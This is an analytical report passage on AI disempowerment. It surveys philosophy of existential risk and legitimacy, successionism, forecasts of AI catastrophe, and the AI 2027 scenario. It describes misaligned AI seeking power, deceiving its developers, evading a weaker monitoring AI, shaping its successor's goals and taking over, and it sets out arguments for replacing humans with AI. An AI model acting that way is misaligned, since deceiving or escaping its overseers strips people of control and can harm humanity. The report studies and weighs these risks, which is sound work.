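The timing of resistance could therefore matter as much as its strength. Strikers have leverage while companies still need their work, and soldiers can refuse orders while the army still needs soldiers. Jedlička allows that unrest might break out suddenly after a long period of disempowerment. If government offices had by then lost most of their ability to work without AI, the rebels could win back formal authority and still be unable to use it.

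## What would be lost if everyone survived

People who gradually lost control of their societies might stay healthy and grow richer, and many might never notice the loss. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what one wants to protect. Early worries about the end of civilization were mostly about extinction, but philosophers later included futures in which humanity survives and wastes its potential. Other philosophers ask who has the right to rule, and by their standards a ruler can wrong people even while making them all happy.

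### From extinction to lost potential

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would prevent everything people could do in that time.

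If extinction is so bad because the future is lost, anything else that destroys the future might be nearly as bad. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) included such cases in his definition of existential risk. He called a disaster "endurable" if its victims could recover or cope, as with a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. A "terminal" disaster kills its victims or irreversibly damages their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison would be terminal for one person, as permanent enslavement would be for a whole people.

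A badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in Bostrom's list of dangers. In a "bang", it kills everyone, perhaps by turning the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. In a "shriek", it takes over and allows only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He thought a small group could also cause a shriek if it controlled the first superintelligence and gave it the group's own peculiar values.

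Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reorganised the list around technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it, but in a way that permanently wastes most of the value it could have created.
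- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, so it could include machine descendants. But if the machines were not conscious, the result would be a flawed realization, because there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. Under this scheme, permanent stagnation is a catastrophe even if people govern themselves happily. Loss of self-government is not a separate class, and matters only if it wastes the future in one of these ways.

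The scheme also explains why people who fear superintelligence may still refuse to ban it forever. Bostrom calculates that a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years would add up to at least $10^{16}$ lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or a hundred million. Settling space and running minds on computers would make the number vastly larger. He therefore proposed a rule called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

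The calculation counts a possible future life as much as an existing one, which Bostrom describes as a simplifying assumption. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of what it calls the techno-utopian approach, objects that such assumptions don't represent what most people want, and that abstract definitions can hide them. The term "technological maturity", for example, sounds neutral, but it implies that a society that chose to stop at a comfortable level would have failed.

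Bostrom gives a better reason for caution that doesn't depend on huge numbers. People may be confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to learn and change course. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that only looked best. Voting to give an AI irrevocable authority would be like making that wish.

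The philosopher Toby Ord made the loss of options central in *The Precipice* (2020). In his account, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

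These three types fit the routes to AI rule fairly well. Critch's automated companies, which compete until they ruin the planet, would produce an undesired dystopia. Capture by a president would produce an enforced one. A popular handover could produce a desired one, and asking people whether they were content would not reveal the mistake.

A comfortable life under a kind AI has plenty of value, so it isn't obviously a dystopia. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value or by the loss of potential, and the two definitions can lead to opposite judgments of this case. Suppose self-governing humans have an even chance of a future worth 100 and one worth 20, which makes 60 on average. An AI offers to rule forever and guarantees a future worth 70. Accepting would raise the expected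 value by 10 but put the future worth 100 permanently out of reach, so humanity would gain by the first definition and lose 30% of its potential by the second.

### How good a surviving future would be

William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks people who care about the long term have focused too much on avoiding catastrophe. In *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), he gives an example with numbers close to his own views. In the example, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

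Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains how a future that looks wonderful could be worth so little. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, almost complete personal freedom, no war and a restored natural world. Its people might still own conscious computer programs and treat them much worse than necessary. If people gave the programs votes instead, the programs might soon outnumber them and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People might also settle for bliss without knowledge or friendship, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives.

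Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many such factors. If five factors each reach 70% of their best level, the future has about 17% ($0.7^5$) of the best feasible value, even though nothing about it looks terrible.

On the scale behind their percentages, a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They accept that, if they are right, people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many wonderful futures. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and many people will see it as a reason to reject the scale.

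Disempowerment is also hard to place on the scale. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a catastrophe and gives such futures a value of roughly zero. That makes sense if an indifferent AI takes over, but a world of healthy, happy people under a kind AI isn't worth zero by any measure of welfare. Its value could only be that low if self-government, or the chance of something far better, accounted for nearly all the value of a future.

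A moderately bad choice does far more harm if it is locked in. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that maxipok would be the right rule if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, but they think many futures fall in between. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become fixed this century, and that people could influence what becomes fixed, when, and whether anything does. A commenter on the summary objected that maxipok was only ever a rule of thumb, as Bostrom himself had written. That is fair, but even as a rule of thumb it gives no reason to prefer a future that achieves half of what is possible to one that achieves a tenth.

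MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He doesn't want anyone to choose the final destination now. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what should come after it. His proposal is a strong argument for keeping AI rule revocable, even for someone who thinks self-government has no value in itself.

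### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than an empty universe because they would contain astronomical amounts of suffering. Writers call the risks of such futures s-risks. Computers could make suffering possible on a scale that biology never allowed, because someone could copy a suffering mind a billion times. This could happen without cruelty if, for example, a company ran conscious programs for their work without realizing that they suffer. People similarly keep tens of billions of farm animals today in conditions that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a moral catastrophe.

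The weight someone gives to suffering can change whether they see humanity's survival as good. Suppose that, if humanity survives, it has a 95% chance of a future worth 20 and a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −200. The average is 19 − 10 = 9. Someone who thinks suffering matters twice as much would count the terrible future as −400, which makes the average −1. But reducing the chance of the terrible future from 5% to 1% would raise that person's average to about 16. People with very different views about suffering can therefore agree on what to prevent.

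Permanent AI rule could do more than anything else to prevent or cause futures in which digital minds suffer. A kind AI could stop anyone from torturing digital minds. In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, nobody prevents such torture. But an AI that was slightly wrong about which minds can suffer could make that error permanent.

### Taking part and understanding

The standards so far concern what a future contains or could still contain. Political philosophers also ask whether a government has the right to make people obey it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher asks this about government by algorithm. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can act within it. He sets aside the possibility that an AI seizes power, because he thinks useful systems could threaten that right even if no AI did so.

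He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they are made. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so he concludes that it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good.

Workers in Amazon's warehouses used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon then adopted an algorithm that assigns each item to wherever there is space, which is more efficient but leaves workers unable to find anything without the algorithm's directions. They understand the system's purpose but can't follow how it works. Danaher expects that taxation, policing and lawmaking could change in the same way, from simple systems to ones that nobody can follow.

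Danaher argues that if an algorithm selects likely tax evaders for an audit, the public needs to know more than that it does this well. People don't need every detail, but he thinks treating citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind decisions that the state enforces on them. He doubts that better design will easily make this possible, since companies and governments keep their methods secret, machines learn rules that their programmers can't explain, and each system depends on many others.

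Danaher does not conclude that governments should scrap the algorithms. They can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than human officials. He judges legitimacy by both procedures and results. If only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses might be acceptable when it produced more accurate verdicts. Terrible decisions might likewise be acceptable if all that mattered was giving everyone a respectful hearing.

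Modern AI can discuss its decisions in ordinary language, which the data-mining systems Danaher had in mind could not. This would help people understand the decisions if the explanations were accurate. It would do much less to help people participate, because an AI ruler could explain the whole budget to every citizen and still give them no part in deciding it.

### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. His usual example is a slave with a kind master who never interferes. The slave can do as he likes today, but only because the master allows it, so he has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination. Tegmark's benevolent dictator fits the example closely, since its critics keep quiet even though most people are happy.

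Unlike a kind human master, who might change his mind, an AI might have goals that make cruelty impossible. In 1997 Pettit described interference as arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected. By that definition, a perfectly aligned AI's interference might not be arbitrary. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he put more emphasis on whether the people themselves control the interference, and an AI that nobody can correct fails that test however good its goals are.

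The later version, in which the master takes an unbreakable vow of kindness, captures the problem better. The slave no longer has to fear a beating, but the master still decides what counts as kind. If they disagree about whether the slave should marry, study or take risks, the master's decision always prevails.

A government can pass Danaher's test and fail Pettit's standard of non-domination, or the reverse. An AI that explains itself clearly and consults everyone, but which nobody can dismiss, may do fairly well by Danaher's standard and badly by Pettit's. An AI whose methods nobody understands, but which voters can easily replace, may do the opposite. Human rule can also involve domination, as it does in a police state.

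Pettit's theory also answers Susan Calvin's claim, in Asimov's story, that people never controlled their future anyway. Domination requires an agent with power over others, and a drought isn't an agent. Her claim would be stronger if the ruling AI were just a collection of programs with no aims.

### If only results matter

On a purely welfare-based view, who decides matters only because it affects how well lives go. Later defenders of AI government rely partly on this view. Whether it favours the most competent ruler depends on what makes a life go well.

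Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the three main accounts of well-being. If well-being consists of good experiences, a contented person loses nothing by having no vote. If it consists of getting what one wants, people who want to govern themselves are worse off under an AI, unless the AI changes what they want. If it includes objective goods such as knowledge and friendship, one could add self-government to the list. Anyone who defends AI rule by appealing to welfare therefore has to choose among these accounts.

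Even someone who cares only about good experiences has a reason to want revocability, which works like insurance. Suppose an irrevocable AI produces a welfare of 90 if its values are right and 10 if they are subtly wrong. A revocable AI produces 80 if its values are right, because people sometimes overrule it foolishly, and 60 if they are wrong, because people eventually notice and correct it. If $q$ is the chance that the values are wrong, the averages are

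$$90 - 80q \quad \text{and} \quad 80 - 20q.$$

Revocable and irrevocable rule are equal when $q$ is one in six. Above that, revocability is better even though it makes government slightly worse in normal times. Nobody can currently show with anything close to that confidence that an AI's values are right, so there is a surprisingly strong welfare case against irrevocable rule for now. The case would weaken if people became able to verify an AI's values, or if they proved so bad at noticing mistakes that being able to revoke its rule never helped.

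### The case for successors

Successionists apply the same concern for welfare to a world without people. They claim that happiness, understanding and love make a life valuable, whether or not it is human, and that an artificial mind might have more of them and keep them for longer. They argue that if the resources that sustain people could support far better lives, it would be selfish for people to insist on keeping those resources.

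The philosopher Derek Shiller openly drew the conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that if people could create artificial beings with better lives, they should bring about their own extinction to make room for them. Moravec welcomed machines as humanity's children. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. Bostrom accepts part of the first premise, since he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is valuable. But he was discussing what humanity might change into, and he didn't conclude that anyone should eliminate humans.

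The view reached a much larger audience on 5 October 2026, when Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has little left to do. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was describing a successor species. Musk didn't say that humans should disappear, and one can want AI to settle the galaxy while people stay on Earth. But he made launching the AI the measure of human success and didn't mention what happens to the humans.

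The philosopher Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of these ideas, mainly objects that a tiny community is planning everyone's future without asking them. Torres claims almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want superintelligence or any other digital successor to take over, and doubts they would change their minds if they understood the paradise that advocates promise. Torres cites no survey, though it would be very surprising if most people favoured their own replacement. Torres also thinks advocates have neglected the transition, which could provoke war as people resisted it.

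Torres uses "pro-extinctionist" very broadly, applying it to the writer Scott Alexander, who had argued against banning smarter-than-human AI forever because that would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander wanted scientists to have time to solve alignment first. Wanting superintelligence, wanting it to rule and wanting humans to go extinct are three different positions, and objections to the last don't automatically apply to the first.

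The philosopher Bernard Williams replied differently in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without people. He thought that anyone who agreed to help them would have misunderstood ethics, which humans practice from a human point of view. A successionist will answer that people have defended racism in a similar way. The comparison isn't exact, because wanting one's own kind to survive is different from mistreating others. But Williams's reply does little to settle what people would owe to artificial minds that already existed.

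Successionists also face an objection from within their own theory. The universe is enormous and people need very little of it, so if successors are as capable as promised, they could leave the Earth to humans and use everything else, with almost no loss of total welfare. The welfare argument may support creating such minds, but it gives hardly any reason to end humanity unless the two can't coexist. Shiller's version relies on competition for the resources of one planet.

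Uncertainty about consciousness makes replacement harder to defend. Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI has experiences, and an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. As a rough calculation, suppose a continuing human future is worth 100, and a successor future is worth 1,000 if the successors are conscious and nothing if they aren't. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness exceeds 10%. But the calculation omits the options of coexisting and of waiting to find out, so meeting this seemingly low threshold doesn't by itself justify replacement.

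By the standards of people who care about filling the universe, very little would be lost by waiting. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of humanity's potential out of reach each year. Spending a thousand years studying consciousness would therefore lose about one part in five million. This doesn't count people who would die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured, but successionists can hardly appeal to those deaths, since they propose to do without people altogether.

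### Four end states compared

The table compares four lasting arrangements. In the first, people govern themselves democratically and have permanently given up superintelligence. In the second, an aligned AI rules well and nobody can remove it. In the third, AI runs the administration, and people keep the laws, staff and equipment they would need to take over from it. In the fourth, conscious AIs live good lives after the last humans have died peacefully.

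| Standard | Humans rule, no superintelligence | Kind AI rule, irrevocable | AI administration, revocable | Conscious successors, no humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Good | Good | Good | Total loss |
| Existential risk (2013 version) | Catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity | Acceptable if the AI creates most of the possible value | Acceptable | Acceptable if their lives realize most of the possible value |
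| Lost potential | Some futures closed by the ban | Loss of every future the AI rejects | Little or no loss | Extinction, unless successors count as humanity |
| Quality of the surviving future | Perhaps far below the best | Depends on the AI's exact values | Promising, because people can correct mistakes | Could be near the best or far below it |
| Suffering risk | Avoids superintelligent cruelty, but not human cruelty | Low if the AI protects every mind that can suffer | Depends on what people permit | Low as long as their lives stay good |
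| Participation and understanding | Good if institutions work | Fails on participation | Good if people really take part and understand | No humans left to take part |
| Non-domination | Good if no group dominates | Fails | Good if people can really take control back | No humans to dominate, but AIs could dominate one another |
| Welfare | Good, but without superintelligent medicine and wealth | Possibly the best for humans | Slightly lower on good days, with insurance | Possibly the highest total |
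| Successionism | Waste of better minds | Acceptable if AIs also flourish | Acceptable if AIs also flourish | Good |

Revocable AI administration doesn't fail outright by any standard, although it meets several only under certain conditions. Each of the other three arrangements fails badly by at least one. People who disagree about ethics therefore have good reason to support revocability, as long as the AI's authority can actually be revoked. A government that lost its skills, as the benefits office did, would move from the third column to the second without anyone choosing the change, and with no assurance that the AI was kind.

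Imagining that everyone knows the facts can show whether a disagreement is about facts or values. If people could prove that an AI would rule kindly forever, the welfare objection to irrevocable rule would disappear, along with most of the fear of suffering, but Pettit's objection would be just as strong. Most of the practical dispute is still about facts, because no such proof exists, and people who would welcome a truly kind AI can agree with Pettit that nobody should be given that power yet.

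Disagreements about human rule without superintelligence are more of a mix of fact and value. People disagree about whether humans could cure ageing or settle other stars without it, and whether a ban on superintelligence could last. They also disagree about how much it matters that trillions of possible people would never exist, and someone who thinks it doesn't matter will see much less wrong with humanity staying small.

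The fourth column assumes that the successors are conscious, which removes the biggest factual question. The remaining dispute is mostly about values, especially whether it matters that humans in particular continue. Consent also matters, but the table leaves it out. The same successors could replace humans after people freely chose to have no more children, after an AI persuaded them not to, or after a massacre.

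AI consciousness would also complicate the arrangement with the most support. If the AI administrators have experiences and wishes, people who can alter them or switch them off at will are their masters, and treating them kindly wouldn't be enough. Pettit's principle protects people from an AI that nobody can dismiss, but it isn't obviously limited to protecting humans. Removing people's power to switch the AI off would protect the AI but make its rule harder to revoke.

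## Dated scenarios and probability estimates, 2022 to 2026

Bostrom set out the takeover argument without saying how likely each step was. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned a probability to each step. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and dated scenarios have since produced many more estimates. These differ widely, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the estimates are for different events.

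### Six premises

Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimated the chance that each of these premises would hold by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did:

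1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
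6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

He had reasons to doubt each step. Collections of specialised programs might do most of the useful work without any system that plans. Ordinary testing might reveal many problems before release. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far short of the defeat of humanity.

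Critics of this method, including Yudkowsky, think multiplying many steps biases the answer downward. People rarely give any step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the total. Someone who gives 80% to each step ends up at 26% after six steps and 11% after ten. People also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, testing and regulation have presumably failed, so 40% may be too low for the fifth premise. Raising it to 80% would double the total.

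The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this point and thought he should add a percentage point or two to his estimate. To check for the other biases, he rewrote the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, as he half admitted, because he already knew the six original numbers. Using fewer steps can also make it harder to see how many things have to go wrong, especially when the estimate is a single direct guess.

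His optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. AI agents have since made the first two premises look much more likely to be true, but treating both as certain would only raise the original 5% to about 10%. A much higher estimate would have to come mainly from the premises about alignment and control.

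The estimate covers only power that misaligned AI takes against human wishes. It leaves out cases where people use AI to dominate others, and cases where humanity knowingly chooses to share power with AI, which Carlsmith says might ultimately be right. In this report's terms, Carlsmith estimated the risk of takeover, not of capture or handover.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith worried that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already concerned about it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much broader group, the people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those it contacted.

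Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control future AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. A third group answered the first question for the next 100 years only, and its median was 5%.

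These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have doubled the median. People often judge an outcome more likely when they are given a vivid account of how it could happen. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for automating every occupation until 2116.

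In another question, respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence would someday exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the wording. The median for the worst outcome was also about 5%, but the only example in that outcome's label is human extinction. A respondent who expected comfortable, permanent rule by AI could have put it under "on balance bad" or even "extremely good".

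Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the extinction question. The low response rate is another reason for caution, because worried researchers may be more willing to answer a survey about AI's future. The results show that concern extends beyond a few activists, but predicting extinction is outside AI researchers' professional experience, and the survey isn't evidence that they can do it.

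The 2023 survey respondents answered before AI agents could do much useful work, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. Traders on Manifold, a prediction-market site, gave a 69% chance that the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome would be above 5% in the next survey.

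### Experts against forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, usually about politics and economics over a year or two. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

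Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Many superforecasters started from how rarely such extreme events happen and how hard it would be to kill everyone, while many AI experts started from what a superintelligence could do. Both starting points are reasonable, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The two groups' forecasts for the next few years were also too similar for early events to show which group was right about 2100.

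A later project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median probability estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups thought AI might well turn out badly over the next thousand years, so they disagreed partly about speed. They also disagreed about how the world usually works, and the discussion didn't change those views.

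Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is evidence against the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, but not direct evidence against their view that extinction is hard to cause.

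Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that separates these two issues. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

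| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get a single estimate, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. At even odds, the figure for 2100 would be roughly 6%. A reader can't take those odds directly from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier work. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) first presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

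Superforecasters don't always estimate lower risks than experts do. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050; experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The experts also gave a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two more of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This outcome is closer to capture than to takeover, and estimates that count only deaths would exclude it.

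### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues used this method with their 272 specialists, who rated only the risks they knew about. One of the 24 risks, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people delegating key decisions to AI, AI making decisions that reduce human control, and the loss of mental ability or feelings of powerlessness that might follow.

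The panel did not put loss of agency among the five most severe risks for 2025 to 2030. On average, it estimated a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophic harm from loss of agency if governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. Compared with no new precautions, these measures lower the estimated chance of such harm from 18% to 11% for power centralization, and from about 17% to 9% for AI pursuing its own goals.

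Some of the experts who wrote about loss of agency were much more worried about the period after those five years. One expected millions of AI agents to form a system so essential that nobody could switch it off to find out what was wrong, and compared this to releasing an invasive species. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, falling only to 5% with precautions, because cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment or lock-in. A third imagined people leaving key decisions to tools from the same two companies, which would then gain influence over everyone. The experts disagreed about who should prevent loss of agency. One blamed careless users, and another blamed the developers who decide how much control users keep.

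The severity scale probably understates this risk. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and violations of rights, but has no category for losing the ability to shape the future. An expert who expected people to become rich, safe and powerless would have had to rate that outcome under rights or democracy.

However, the study's threshold for "catastrophic" harm is low enough to put $100 billion in losses in the same category as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues note that such a dictatorship might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead. Their experts may also be unusually worried, since some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which participants put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but those participants were considering a catastrophe that killed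 about 800 million people.

### AI 2027

A percentage gives little information about how a catastrophe would happen. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the whole process, with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that correctly predicted American restrictions on chip exports and $100 million training runs.

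The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They drew on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They didn't choose the first ending in advance, and they added a more hopeful one afterwards. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as a fast one, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

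The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company with a lead of a few months. Decisions pass to its AI in stages:

1. In 2026, AI writes much of the code and speeds up research, while people decide what to study.
2. In early 2027, AI takes over almost all the coding. Researchers become managers of AI teams.
3. By September, a model called Agent-4 does the research better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies work at about 50 times human speed, and the staff struggle to follow them.
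4. Agent-4 starts designing its successor, including the successor's goals. OpenBrain relies on an older, weaker AI to watch it.

The older AI reports signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, knowing that China is close behind. The two endings follow from this decision.

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of humanity's. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, so officials come to rely on it for policy and military planning and let it direct a rapidly growing robot economy. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. The successor serves the AIs, though people think it will protect both countries. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without human help, the successor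 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers catch it lying, shut it down and build new models whose reasoning they can read. These eventually lead to an aligned superintelligence, which makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, and people become extremely rich. This ending avoids takeover but comes very close to capture, because the small committee that controls the superintelligence has more power than any government in history.

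The race ending also combines several of the routes to AI rule. Until the last stage, the AI takes almost nothing by force. People delegate research because the AI does it better, policy because its advice is good, and the enforcement of peace because they don't trust each other. By the time it attacks, it already has real authority over nearly everything. The scenario's weakest part is its speed, since it requires factories, robots and political trust all to grow within about three years.

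### How the predictions have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened and found that most of its general descriptions had held. Personal-assistant agents appeared in mid-2025 but were slow to attract users, while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

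Some developments came more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI sped up the company's research less than the scenario had assumed. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

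The average combines easy predictions with important ones, and the results for the two differ greatly. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. A reply there said that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast, and that customers presumably pay for real usefulness. That is fair, but the research figure matters most because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

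In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

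Their forecasts had already moved in both directions. In February, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update changed little. Now all of the November authors think a "superhuman AI researcher", one that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

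They reached these dates with several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgment about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027, and extending the share of work that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI helps them suggest mid-2028. Among the runs of the team's own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

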